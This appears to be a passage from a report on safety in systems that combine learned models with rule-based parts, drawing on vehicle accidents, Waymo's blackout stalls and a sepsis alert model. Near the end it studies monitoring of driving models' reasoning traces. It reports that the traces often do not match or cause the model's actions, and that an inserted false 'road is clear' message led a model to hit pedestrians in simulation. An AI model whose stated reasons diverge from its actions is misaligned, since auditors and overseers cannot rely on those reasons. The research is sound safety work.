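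Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, connects the learned model to an earlier part of the event. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane on foot, before the Nissan hit her, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. She did leave the lane, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach someone in a crosswalk. A readable rule requiring this would have lowered the car's speed, though nobody has calculated how much that would have changed the collision.

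He also argues that the software should have treated the collision in the next lane as a warning. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but its planning did not account for one. Exponent, too, names the failure to anticipate that the woman might end up in the car's lane as a contributing factor.

The dragging was arguably an interaction hazard. Exponent found that no hardware failure or software fault contributed to the accident. The tracker lost accuracy at very close range, where the car's body blocked its sensors, but the response rule relied on the tracker at that range. Moving out of traffic could have been the safer response to a real side collision.

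Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the problem to one component, the collision detection subsystem, which it describes as defective in all 950 units of the driverless software. It says that a software update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. This description and Exponent's can both be true, because Exponent looked for departures from the design, whereas a safety recall also covers designs that turn out to be unsafe. The wrong map label was an ordinary error in either case.

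Koopman's preferred remedy, which doesn't depend on this distinction, is for the car to wait after any collision until a remote operator has assessed the situation. Cruise's remote staff were connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. If the car had waited a few seconds, a person would have been connected before the dragging began. That person might not have kept the car still, though, since the remote staff first reported a "minor collision".

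### Überlingen: opposite instructions without a learned model

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system with fixed, published logic. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and, if a collision threatens, issues an instruction to climb or descend. The units in two aircraft coordinate, so one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

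A centre in Zurich was controlling the two aircraft, and one controller there was working two stations alone. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller, whose display did not show TCAS instructions, repeated his instruction to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed him and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

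In its 2004 report, Germany's aircraft accident bureau, the BFU, named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS instruction as immediate causes. It also found that international rules, operating manuals and the manufacturer's guidance on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. For example, the Tupolev's manual gave great weight to the controller's instructions. Maintenance work that night had disabled part of the centre's own conflict warning and its main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach the centre by phone.

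The contradiction between the two instructions was an interaction hazard, because each instruction was dangerous only in combination with the other. TCAS's advice would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. The controller's instruction would also have separated them if the Boeing had stayed level, as he had reason to expect. But staffing, maintenance and the controller's late reaction were separate failures, so this accident is no purer an example of an interaction hazard than Tempe.

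A trained person can read the logic of TCAS, but that did not prevent the collision. Conflicts between TCAS and controllers' instructions were also already known. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had come close to each other after a crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the opposite one from TCAS.

### How much does opacity add?

Überlingen shows that this kind of hazard can arise without opacity. The controller received no message that TCAS had instructed the Boeing to descend, and he could have used one without knowing how TCAS had calculated its advice. The Uber operator could likewise have used a warning that the car had detected an emergency, even if neither she nor the engineers understood the classifier. The warning might still have come too late to save the pedestrian.

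Much of what went wrong in all three accidents happened because one part of the system acted without information that another part had, or relied on another part in a situation that part wasn't suited for. Engineers can correct such problems by changing a rule, a display or an order of priority, without changing the learned model itself. After the Tempe accident, Uber did this by making path prediction less dependent on a stable object classification.

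Opacity matters more when engineers try to find such a problem in advance. Someone who reads Uber's rules can see that frequent changes of class will erase an object's history, but not how often the classifier will reclassify a person pushing a bicycle at night. If the classifier is a neural network, engineers can find that out only by testing, and the tests may miss the combination of conditions that causes the problem.

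Engineers could calculate the instruction TCAS would give for any pair of flight paths, but they could only predict what the pilots would do. A better comparison would be between the same car with a readable classifier and with a learned one, but nobody could have built the readable version to work as well.

Opacity can also make it harder to decide which part should have priority. After Überlingen, international aviation rules made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it. Engineers could defend that choice by analysing TCAS's logic and simulating many encounters. They later improved the logic so that TCAS reverses its advice more reliably when one crew moves the wrong way. With a learned model, they would have to defend the same choice mainly with test results, which provide the least evidence about rare encounters.

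The accidents therefore support only the limited claim that opacity can make interaction hazards harder to predict and repairs harder to justify. The hazard at Überlingen did not require opacity, and neither car accident shows how much opacity contributed.

### What the records did and didn't recover

In Tempe, the data showed the class, predicted path and planned action at each stage, so investigators could trace how a change of class led to a wrong prediction. They could also check the operator's statement to the NTSB that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet had recorded no interaction at that time, and the streaming provider's records showed a television programme playing throughout the trip.

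The data didn't show why the software classified her as a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object at the next. In San Francisco, Exponent could explain somewhat more, because the position of the woman's body accounted for what the lidars had missed. Neither account identifies the features inside a model that led to a particular classification. Uber didn't need that information for the repairs it made to its path prediction.

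The Cruise case also shows how an incomplete record can mislead people even when the full one exists. Within minutes, the company had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan's role but not the dragging. While only this clip was available, staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 in the morning, but nobody received a notification until 6:28. By then, an engineer had found the car's later movement in data from the remote assistance centre and had told colleagues at 3:45.

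More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise tried to show the regulators the full video but didn't point out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept some of them from seeing it properly. The law firm found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not disclosed the car's movement, and suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. A forensic review couldn't establish which video the department had seen.

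None of this confusion came from a neural network that people couldn't understand. A regulator with direct access to the full recording would have seen the dragging at once. But it might not have settled every detail. In Exponent's reconstruction, the woman landed face down on the road before the car reached her, while notes of a remote operator's account describe her as "flung onto hood of AV". Koopman accepts the operator's version.

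### The limits of three accidents

Like simulations, accident reports can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how common it is. They also leave out the times the same rules helped. Uber's delay may have prevented many needless emergency stops, and Cruise's pull-over rule may have moved cars out of danger after minor collisions. An engineer would have to weigh these cases against the harm to judge either rule, but none of the reports includes a count of them.

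Cruise estimated in its recall notice that its problem would lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over five million miles when the accident happened. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision by then was between 5 and 39 percent. The accident therefore fits the higher rate better than the lower one, but a single event isn't enough to determine the rate.

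Regulators were worried about more than the narrow defect in the recall. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether Cruise cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general. It had received two reports of crashes with pedestrians and identified two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

The choice of cases adds another bias. Investigators reconstruct accidents in detail because somebody was killed or badly hurt, and they know the outcome when they look for causes. A rule that discards tracking history looks reckless in light of the Tempe timeline, but it may have seemed harmless among hundreds of other design choices. The simulations of what would have happened otherwise also come largely from companies with an interest in the results. Koopman recommends reading both Cruise reports assuming that the company's advisers wrote them to present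 Cruise as favourably as possible.

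## Observation of systems in service

The companies and hospitals that run such systems record uneventful days as well as accidents, so unlike accident investigators, they could report how often a design works. Some of this data is public for Waymo's robotaxis, which stalled in San Francisco during a blackout, and for a secret formula that triggers sepsis alerts in hospitals.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

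On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution early in its deployment, and says it worked during smaller outages.

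The table combines city records from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) with details that Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way |
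| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

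Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and in which, by California's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote after a city hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it probably confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

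The city counted 42 incidents involving robotaxis, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The car at the substation is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account that dark signals caused no notable problems for the first few hours, though it may have stopped for another reason.

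The city's emergency dispatchers called a hotline for reporting stalled cars 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. At the hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the backup failed for the same reason as the main service. The mayor ended up texting the locations of stalled cars to Waymo's chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

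Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise accident, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. The blackout fits the definition of an interaction hazard if the standard for the remote staff is to answer each request correctly, but if they are expected to answer promptly, the remote service was too small.

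### How the backlog grows

Suppose 20 remote staff each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can clear 40 a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send 20 a minute. If these requests are independent, more than 40 will arrive in only about one minute out of 40,000, and the staff will soon catch up.

A blackout gives all the cars the same reason to send a request. If 60 requests arrive each minute and 40 are answered, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 300/40 = 7.5 minutes. Every car that sends a request after the fourth minute waits more than two minutes. The safeguard for uncertain cases relies on the cars not all needing it at the same time.

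The next table varies the example. It assumes a fleet so large that the waiting cars don't noticeably reduce the number of new requests.

| Situation | Requests a minute | Useful answers a minute | Cars waiting after 15 minutes | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60 | 40 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| A quarter of the answers are wasted | 60 | 30 | 450 | 15 minutes |
| Twice as many cars and staff | 120 | 80 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
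| Cars ask half as often | 30 | 40 | No lasting backlog | Short |

An answer is wasted if it reaches a car that is blocked by another robotaxi, and the car has to send another request later. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed robotaxis blocking each other in pictures of the blackout and speculated that poor sorting of requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Hiring in proportion to the fleet isn't enough because, as the third row shows, the wait stays the same but twice as many cars block the streets.

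A backlog also outlasts its cause. If requests in the first example fall to 30 a minute after 15 minutes, the staff need another 30 minutes to clear the 300 waiting cars. This may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended service. The cars also still had to park or return to their depots, some through the same dark junctions.

As with Uber's classifier, engineers can't tell from the rule "if unsure, ask and wait" how often the cars will be unsure at a dark signal. Smaller outages gave Waymo some evidence of how often this happens, but not of what happens when hundreds of cars need answers at once.

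### What changed afterwards

Waymo told the CPUC in January 2026 that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner. It said it can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

With the second change, people check fewer crossings. Whether this makes the crossings more dangerous depends on how often the remote staff used to tell a car to wait, which Waymo hasn't published. If they did so once in 10,000 requests, the check prevented few mistakes, but if they did so once in 20, losing it could matter a great deal.

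The check can also introduce an error. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

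According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff only give advice, which the car can reject. In Austin, a Waymo car followed wrong advice from a remote agent. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Both explanations are unlikely, since the agent worked in Michigan and the car was standing still.

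After the blackout, California's two robotaxi regulators, the CPUC and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), said they were looking into it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Neither appears to have published a finding on its cause. In August 2026, CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of California, after asking how the company protects riders during major disruptions. A San Diego transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the blackout as an example. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff replied that road safety is the DMV's responsibility and that wider policy belongs in a separate proceeding, which is still open.

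Waymo's two changes concern dark signals, but other events can also stop many cars at once. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that robotaxis stuck in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked streets for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again that November, after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

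### A secret sepsis score and its alarm threshold

Researchers have measured failures much more completely in hospitals, because patient records contain both the model's output and what happened next. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients treated early are more likely to survive. In 2018, the medical-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a fixed threshold, a simple rule alerts staff.

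The first version was a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve. Anyone with the weights could have recomputed the score, so the model was a black box only because Epic kept it proprietary. The second version, released in 2022, adds up the results of many small decision trees that use 66 inputs. Publishing it would let outsiders test it, but a doctor still couldn't follow it by hand.

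The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model did badly in an early independent test. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 7 percent of the stays. The model's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5, and Epic's own documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reported that the alerts missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at the hospital's threshold.

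Epic disputed the study. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, and later researchers suspect this contributed to its poor results. A score that rises after a doctor has ordered antibiotics partly reflects the doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. An outsider with access to the formula could have noticed this problem without studying any patients.

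*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The second version outperformed the first at every site, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

The same threshold does not suit every hospital. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the alert had to go off at a score of 14 at the University of Michigan but at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Epic suggests starting with 25 and adjusting it after local tests. A hospital that skipped those tests could miss many more cases than it expected, even though the score and the alert rule both worked as designed.

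Even a well-chosen threshold produces mostly false alarms. In the Michigan data, about 41 patients per 1,000 visits developed sepsis. The alert went off for 25 of them and for about 163 patients who never developed it. These figures exclude the 30 percent of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within the first hour and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage.

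Hospitals often mute repeated alerts, and the 2026 validation recommends this to reduce the burden on staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied records from 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts and found that muting can remove important alerts (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The second version had an AUC of 0.86 when they judged it by each patient's highest score. When they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUC to 0.53, little better than guessing.

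In a hypothetical case, a patient arrives at 8 a.m. and scores 27 at 9 a.m., above the alert threshold of 25. A doctor responds to the alert and finds no infection, and the software mutes further alerts until 5 p.m. The score jumps to 60 at 2 p.m., but nobody receives a second alert, and at 4 p.m. the patient has sepsis. This is an interaction hazard because the score rose as it should and the muting rule worked as the hospital intended.

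The timing of alerts at Tufts suggests that such cases could be common. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6 percent of scores reached the threshold, compared with less than 3 percent later. An alert in those two hours silences the system until between the eighth and tenth hour. Of the sepsis cases, 72 percent began within the first 12 hours.

Tuttle and colleagues applied the muting rule to stored scores that no clinician had seen, so the study doesn't show that anyone missed a case. A doctor might also watch a patient more closely after a false alert. The study is a preprint from one hospital group, which used Epic's general version of the model without tuning it to its own patients, whereas all four health systems in the larger study had tuned theirs. A muting rule that lets an alert through when the score has risen sharply might keep most of the benefit, but a hospital would have to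 test it on its own records first.

### Override rates that companies do not publish

The sepsis researchers could calculate error rates because they had every score, including those of patients who stayed well. Waymo has published how many dark signals its cars crossed during the blackout and how many long stops they made, but not how many requests for confirmation they sent, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often a car needed help at a dark signal.

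The city doesn't know how long each stop lasted or where it happened, because Waymo treats the detailed reports it sends to the CPUC as confidential. At the March hearing, the company also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars. Two weeks earlier, it had published worldwide figures of about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles, but these figures don't show how many agents were available on 20 December. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialised team within the remote staff could move a stopped car.

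Senator Markey's office asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to say. Companies also don't generally publish how often, or why, a rule-based supervisor inside the car changes or blocks what a learned controller proposes. The frequency of these interventions is the most useful missing figure for systems that combine learned and interpretable parts, because it would show how much their safety depends on the supervisor.

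The override rate alone is easy to misread. Suppose two fleets each report one override per 1,000 km, but nine out of ten overrides prevent a dangerous manoeuvre in the first fleet, while nine out of ten are false alarms in the second. The first fleet needs to improve its learned controller, and the second needs to improve its rule. A falling rate could mean that the controller has improved or that somebody has loosened the rule. Waymo similarly argues that only an expert who reviews each of its cars' stops can tell whether the car needed help. The city replied that it would like to review the stops with the company.

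High mileage can't replace these records. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, which is enough to measure how often individual cars have common problems. But a blackout that affects 829 cars counts as one event, and a fleet can drive many millions of miles without encountering another of that size. To learn from the few that occur, an outside analyst would need the time of each request and answer, what the car proposed to do, and which rule made it wait.

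## What hazard analysts, standards bodies and regulators conclude

Even if companies published the records that outsiders lack, someone would have to decide which records a machine should keep. Hazard analysts have a method for deciding this, and standards bodies and regulators have begun to set their own requirements. Both reflect expert judgement about what a mixed system needs, and neither shows whether systems built that way have fewer accidents.

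### Looking for hazards when no part is broken

Many hazard methods are used to work out what happens when a part malfunctions. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted one of these, the chemical industry's hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). A team of experts goes through a system element by element and combines guide words such as "no" or "less" with what each element does. For an underwater robot that has to find its dock, the team considered "no action" and found that the robot could drift on an erratic path. One cause was missing camera data, and one remedy was a second guidance system based on sound. Qi and colleagues also apply the guide words to the layers inside the network and to the development of the learned model, where careless labelling lowers the model's accuracy.

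But HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the design, and an interaction hazard needs no such deviation. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work, looks at commands instead. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) describes four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what feedback each controller receives.
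3. For each command, find the situations in which it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out why a controller might do this, including cases where every part works.

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries patients around a hospital site and crosses a tram line. A learned model reports obstacles and their distances. A rule-based supervisor brakes when an obstacle is within stopping distance and releases the brakes when the model no longer reports one. An attendant on board can also release the brakes by hand.

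The losses are injuries to people inside or outside the shuttle. One hazard is that the shuttle gets too close to a person to stop in time, and another is that it stands on the tram line. Commands go from the attendant to the supervisor and from the supervisor to the brakes. Feedback goes from the model to the supervisor and then to the attendant, whose display shows only the word "obstacle". The table gives three results of the last two steps.

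| Unsafe control action | How it can happen with every part working | Log entries an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor doesn't brake for a person within stopping distance | The model overestimates the distance by an amount its developers accepted, but the rule has no margin for this | Reported distance and its uncertainty, a second measurement such as radar, the threshold in force, versions of the model and the rule |
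| The supervisor keeps the brakes on while the shuttle stands on the tram line | The model takes steam from a drain for an obstacle, and the rule has no term for tram lines | The rule that held the brakes, its release condition, the shuttle's position, the camera image, the time of any alert to the attendant |
| The attendant releases the brakes with a child in front | After many false alarms, the attendant looks out, sees nobody and assumes another one | What the display showed and when, the attendant's input, earlier alarms and overrides on that shift |

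The entries come from several components, so they need a common clock. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective article without new data, recommends a similar record for AI systems in general, with the evidence behind each action, the uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised the action. That would cover most of the first two rows. In the case of the child in front of the shuttle, an auditor would also need to know what the attendant could see.

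The analysis also suggests repairs that do not require anyone to understand the learned model. A designer could forbid the shuttle from entering the crossing until the far side is clear, and could show the attendant a picture of the obstacle. In Tempe, a diagram of the control structure would have shown that the operator received no signal when the car began its one-second delay, although such gaps are easier to notice after an accident.

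STPA helps less with the learned model itself. An analyst can write "the model reports an obstacle that isn't there" about any detector, but can't tell from the control structure diagram that steam will cause this error or how often it will happen. Engineers have to find that out by testing.

### Should there be a black box at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that many of these systems shouldn't contain a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If the explanation differs in a tenth of cases, it is wrong about those cases, and users can't tell in advance which ones they are.

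She also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. For records with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, she finds the difference is often small or absent. A short list of rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts whose formula is secret. Her reason is that many models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. She suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

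Camera images are the obvious difficulty, since nobody has written usable rules for detecting pedestrians from pixels. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples. A person can see which examples were matched but can't recompute the similarity scores, so part of the network is still a black box.

Supporters of combining black-box AI with interpretable systems accept the black box and use rules to limit what it can do. Their best argument is the Simplex proof, which holds however bad the learned controller is. Kasneci and Kasneci apply the same principle to AI agents by letting the model only propose actions and keeping the power to authorise them outside it. Low-risk actions can run automatically, riskier ones need a person's confirmation, and the riskiest need an independent check.

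A supporter of Rudin's view can reply that the rules often take their inputs from another black box, which makes the whole system look easier to audit than it is, as the reasoning shortcuts showed. Designers can avoid this by writing rules about quantities that a simple sensor measures, such as the distance to the nearest solid object. But a rule such as "stop for a school bus that is loading children" requires a component that recognises school buses.

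Others would train one network to steer directly from camera images and judge it by testing. Gao, Huang and colleagues point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) that such end-to-end models have no explicit safety constraints. The best argument for a single network is that systems split into parts lose information at every connection, and repairing one part can make the whole worse. Examiners also license human drivers by watching them drive, not by inspecting how they decide.

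Testing is difficult because a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that such crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles. At Waymo's four million miles a week, that would take 75 weeks, and engineers would have to argue again after each retraining that the result still holds. Formal verification can't replace this testing because it doesn't yet scale to networks of this size. A mixed system needs the same mileage to test for any accidents that its supervisor doesn't provably prevent.

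Rudin's test seems right for a sepsis score, because developers can fit an interpretable model to the same records and compare it with the black box. For street scenes, no interpretable model performs as well, so the practical choice is between a black box with a rule-based supervisor and one without. The supervisor is worth having if its rules use measurements that don't share the black box's errors; otherwise the case for it is much weaker.

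### When most decisions come with an explanation

One compromise is to let readable rules decide the easy cases and a black box decide the hard ones. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, start with a trained black box and use its predictions to train rules that take over some of its cases. They define the model's transparency as the share of cases decided by the rules, and let the developer trade it against accuracy.

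The share of decisions a hospital can explain can mislead an auditor. Suppose the hospital's rules decide 900 of 1,000 cases and get 3 wrong, and a black box decides the other 100 and gets 12 wrong. The hospital can truthfully report that it can explain 90 percent of its decisions, but 12 of the 15 errors are among the decisions it can't explain. An auditor who checks 50 decisions at random has about a 55 percent chance of finding none of the black box's errors. If all 50 came from the black box's cases, the auditor would almost certainly find several.

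The black box's own test results can also mislead. If it would get 8 of the 900 easy cases wrong, its accuracy over all 1,000 cases is 98 percent, and its supplier may advertise that figure. On the 100 hard cases it receives, it is right 88 percent of the time. Both figures are correct, but a hospital that plans its staffing around 98 percent will check too few of the hard cases. This could become an interaction hazard, because the router has changed which patients' cases the black box receives.

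Setting a target for the share of decisions that are explained can also increase errors. If the hospital extends its rules to 50 of the hard cases, the rules might get 10 wrong where the black box would have got 6 wrong. The explained share would then rise from 90 to 95 percent, but total errors would rise from 15 to 19. The auditor should therefore ask for the error rates of both the rules and the black box, and for the severity of their errors, before considering the explained share.

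### Does a written reason open the black box?

Some driving models write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before they produce a path. This reasoning trace doesn't make the model interpretable, for the reasons given for Alpamayo in the first section. It could be useful evidence for an audit if it describes the scene correctly, the car's actions match it, and the path depends on it. Studies published in 2026 found problems with all three conditions.

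Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 reasoning traces from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, each paired with the path the model proposed. They judged 50 of the traces unreliable, mostly because the trace cited something the images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Traces about keeping in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for traces about changing lanes. In 26 of the 100 pairs with a reliable trace, the path didn't match the trace. An auditor could therefore have trusted 74 of the 150 traces, about half. Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, and one person labelled most of them, so the share on ordinary roads may be quite different.

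However, 7 of the 26 paths that departed from a reliable trace were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed one. Yu and colleagues therefore propose a monitor that compares the trace with the path while the car drives. Its best version measures the path against the lane, because a path that follows a bend otherwise looks like a lane change. It caught most of the unsafe mismatches but also gave many false alarms, and it can't catch a dangerous path that matches its trace.

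Agreement between trace and path doesn't show that one caused the other. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in a driving simulator by replacing a model's trace with other text and leaving everything else unchanged. The ORION model usually acted as its trace described. When the researchers inserted a text that had preceded braking, ORION's planned path over the next three seconds became 0.44 m shorter on average. Shuffling the words of that text had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 m. The text therefore affected the path, but not through its meaning. Trace and path probably agreed because both depended on the same images.

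Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its trace. When the trace falsely mentioned a car on an empty road, the model's vehicle travelled 20 m less in six seconds. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the simulator's images differ from the model's training data, which probably makes the model rely more on text than it would on a real road.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real driving and found a weaker effect. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's trace moved its path by at most 19 percent as much as blanking its cameras did. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave the same model contradictory reasons in a single scene and saw no change in its path. The three results are compatible if the trace has a modest influence that grows when the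 images are unfamiliar, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether a model's path ended to the left or right, as its text had indicated. The two matched in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5, no better than chance, and in 187 of 202 for a model called AutoVLA. The Alpamayo figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because its traces often describe a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. AutoVLA's text predicted its direction well, yet deleting the text changed its path more than altering the text's content did. An auditor who checked only for agreement would trust AutoVLA's stated reasons far more than the experiment justifies.

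*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) explains that a path derived from the trace must agree with it, but the two can also agree when the model computes the path another way. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by Alpamayo's developers, acknowledges that imitating good examples doesn't guarantee that actions follow the written reasons. When the developers rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, its score rose, but the actions matched it less well and the paths became less accurate.

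A designer who strengthens the link between a model's reasoning trace and its actions to help auditors also increases the effect of mistaken reasoning on the car. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 by repeatedly inserting the false message that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never crashed when a stopped car was in the lane. Without the false message, it always stopped.

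Gao and colleagues train a model on the decision records of rule-based planners to get better traces. In simulation, this reduced the average path error by up to half. They argue that the reasons are tied to the actions by construction. That is true of the planners, whose recorded steps determined their paths. But the trained network has only learned to produce similar text and paths, and it could still compute the path without using the text. Testing this would require swapping the text, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

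For now, auditors should treat a trace as evidence that may be wrong, and check it against the camera images and the path. Engineers should log the trace with the images and the path, in addition to the entries in the shuttle table.

### What official texts require

Five official texts are relevant to mixed systems, and they differ in legal force and subject. The 2025 National Academies report is advice for US engineers and research funders. The European aviation regulator, EASA, published its proposal on AI trustworthiness, *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*, in November 2025. *ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) is an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which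 covers the computers that run power stations, waterworks and factories. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems.

| Text | Status | On monitoring, logging or override | Parts or combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
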